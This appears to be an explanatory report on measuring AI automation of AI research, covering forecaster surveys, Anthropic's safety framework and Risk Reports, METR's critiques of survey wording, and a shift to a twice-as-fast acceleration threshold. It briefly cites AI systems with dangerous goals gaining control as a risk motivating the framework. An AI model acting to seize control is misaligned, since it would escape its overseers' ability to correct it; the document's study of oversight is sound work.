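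An expected result can't move a forecast far, however good the test is. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of the estimates after success and after failure, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose an expert puts the chance of real automation at 20 per cent, thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI will beat people on RE-Bench, and would lower the automation estimate to 5 per cent if it didn't. Success can then raise that estimate only to (20 − 0.1 × 5) / 0.9, or 21.7 per cent, a much smaller change than failure would cause.

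METR takes the answers about month-long projects as partial support for using longer time horizons to help predict research automation. That support comes almost entirely from the superforecasters, whose estimate more than doubled, while the experts' median hardly moved. Perhaps the experts already expected AI to succeed at such projects, or thought that something else, such as computing power, would limit progress. They did change their minds when given a different milestone, judging a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

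The study had 18 participants, so a few different answers could change either median, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Only five of the eight experts had a relevant advanced degree or experience of machine learning research. The study measured opinions about tests, so it can't show whether success on month-long projects predicts faster progress.

### Research tasks in safety frameworks

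A safety framework is a company's policy on which AI abilities call for which precautions. Anthropic includes automated research in its framework because rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries or let AI systems with dangerous goals gain control. Its industry-wide recommendations cover AI that can fully automate, "or otherwise dramatically accelerate", the work of large, first-rate research teams.

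Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, shows how a company uses research tasks for ruling out. It covered Claude Opus 4.6 and drew on several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | 21.24 of 45 solved on average |
| Internal tasks in improving machine learning code | At or near saturation on most |
| Scaled-down versions of Anthropic's research projects | 0.613, above the rule-out threshold of 0.6 |
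| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher |
| Pace of model improvement | Roughly steady, with low confidence |

The designer of the scaled-down projects set the threshold at 0.6 by judgement. A lower score would have ruled out the model being equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The score of 0.613 meant that the test could no longer rule this out, but it didn't show that the model was equivalent.

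Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey, which asked whether Opus 4.6, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff said the model couldn't manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Contrived tasks tend not to test these abilities. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

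### METR's review of the February report

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey that replaced the tests because its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Staff who put the probability at 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as those who put it at 49 per cent. Even if all staff chose this answer, the risk could still be high. METR recommended offering an option such as "less than 1 per cent", or letting people write in any figure.

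Five of the 16 had initially given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but warned that questioning only the people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it.

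The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling the capability level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had a further reason to doubt that staff could judge AI's effect on their own work, based on its trial with open-source developers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied mainly on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any credible claim, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Contrived tasks were still useful for ruling out substantial automation at this point, but METR needed other evidence too. It also recommended that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently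 the company turns computing power into better models.

### Measuring acceleration instead

By July 2026, Anthropic had a new threshold. According to Cotra, the company crosses it if its models improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, rather than growth in computing power or other resources. This addresses METR's objection about partial automation, because the threshold no longer depends on whether AI can replace anyone.

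In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the company below the new threshold. Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the version METR read, Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

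In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning. In a filing that month for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

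With estimates this close to two, the burden of proof matters more than the central figure. METR's interval for the 1.9-fold increase includes values well below and well above two. On this evidence, a company would have to take precautions if its rule requires them unless it can show that the acceleration is below two, but it could wait if the rule requires them only once it has shown that the acceleration is above two.

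Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that a company whose model crosses a threshold without apparent harm will rewrite the threshold or find a way round it. Mowshowitz finds the new wording on research automation acceptable, if harder to parse, but wants companies to honour thresholds even when this seems unnecessary.

Measuring acceleration also gives a late warning. In a February report, Anthropic's best estimate was that progress had been steady for about a year, but METR now dates the faster trend from October 2025, four months before that report. METR's review of the July models came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it covered. In that time, a company progressing at twice the old pace makes more than seven months' worth of progress by the old standard.

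The new threshold still needs good tests, because Anthropic and METR measure the pace largely with an index built from benchmarks. Mowshowitz gives an example of how much the choice of measure can matter. On Anthropic's test of how well a model could substitute for its researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3 and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8. On the index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 many general skills because it was meant only for internal work. If so, the index would understate progress in the models that do most to speed up research.
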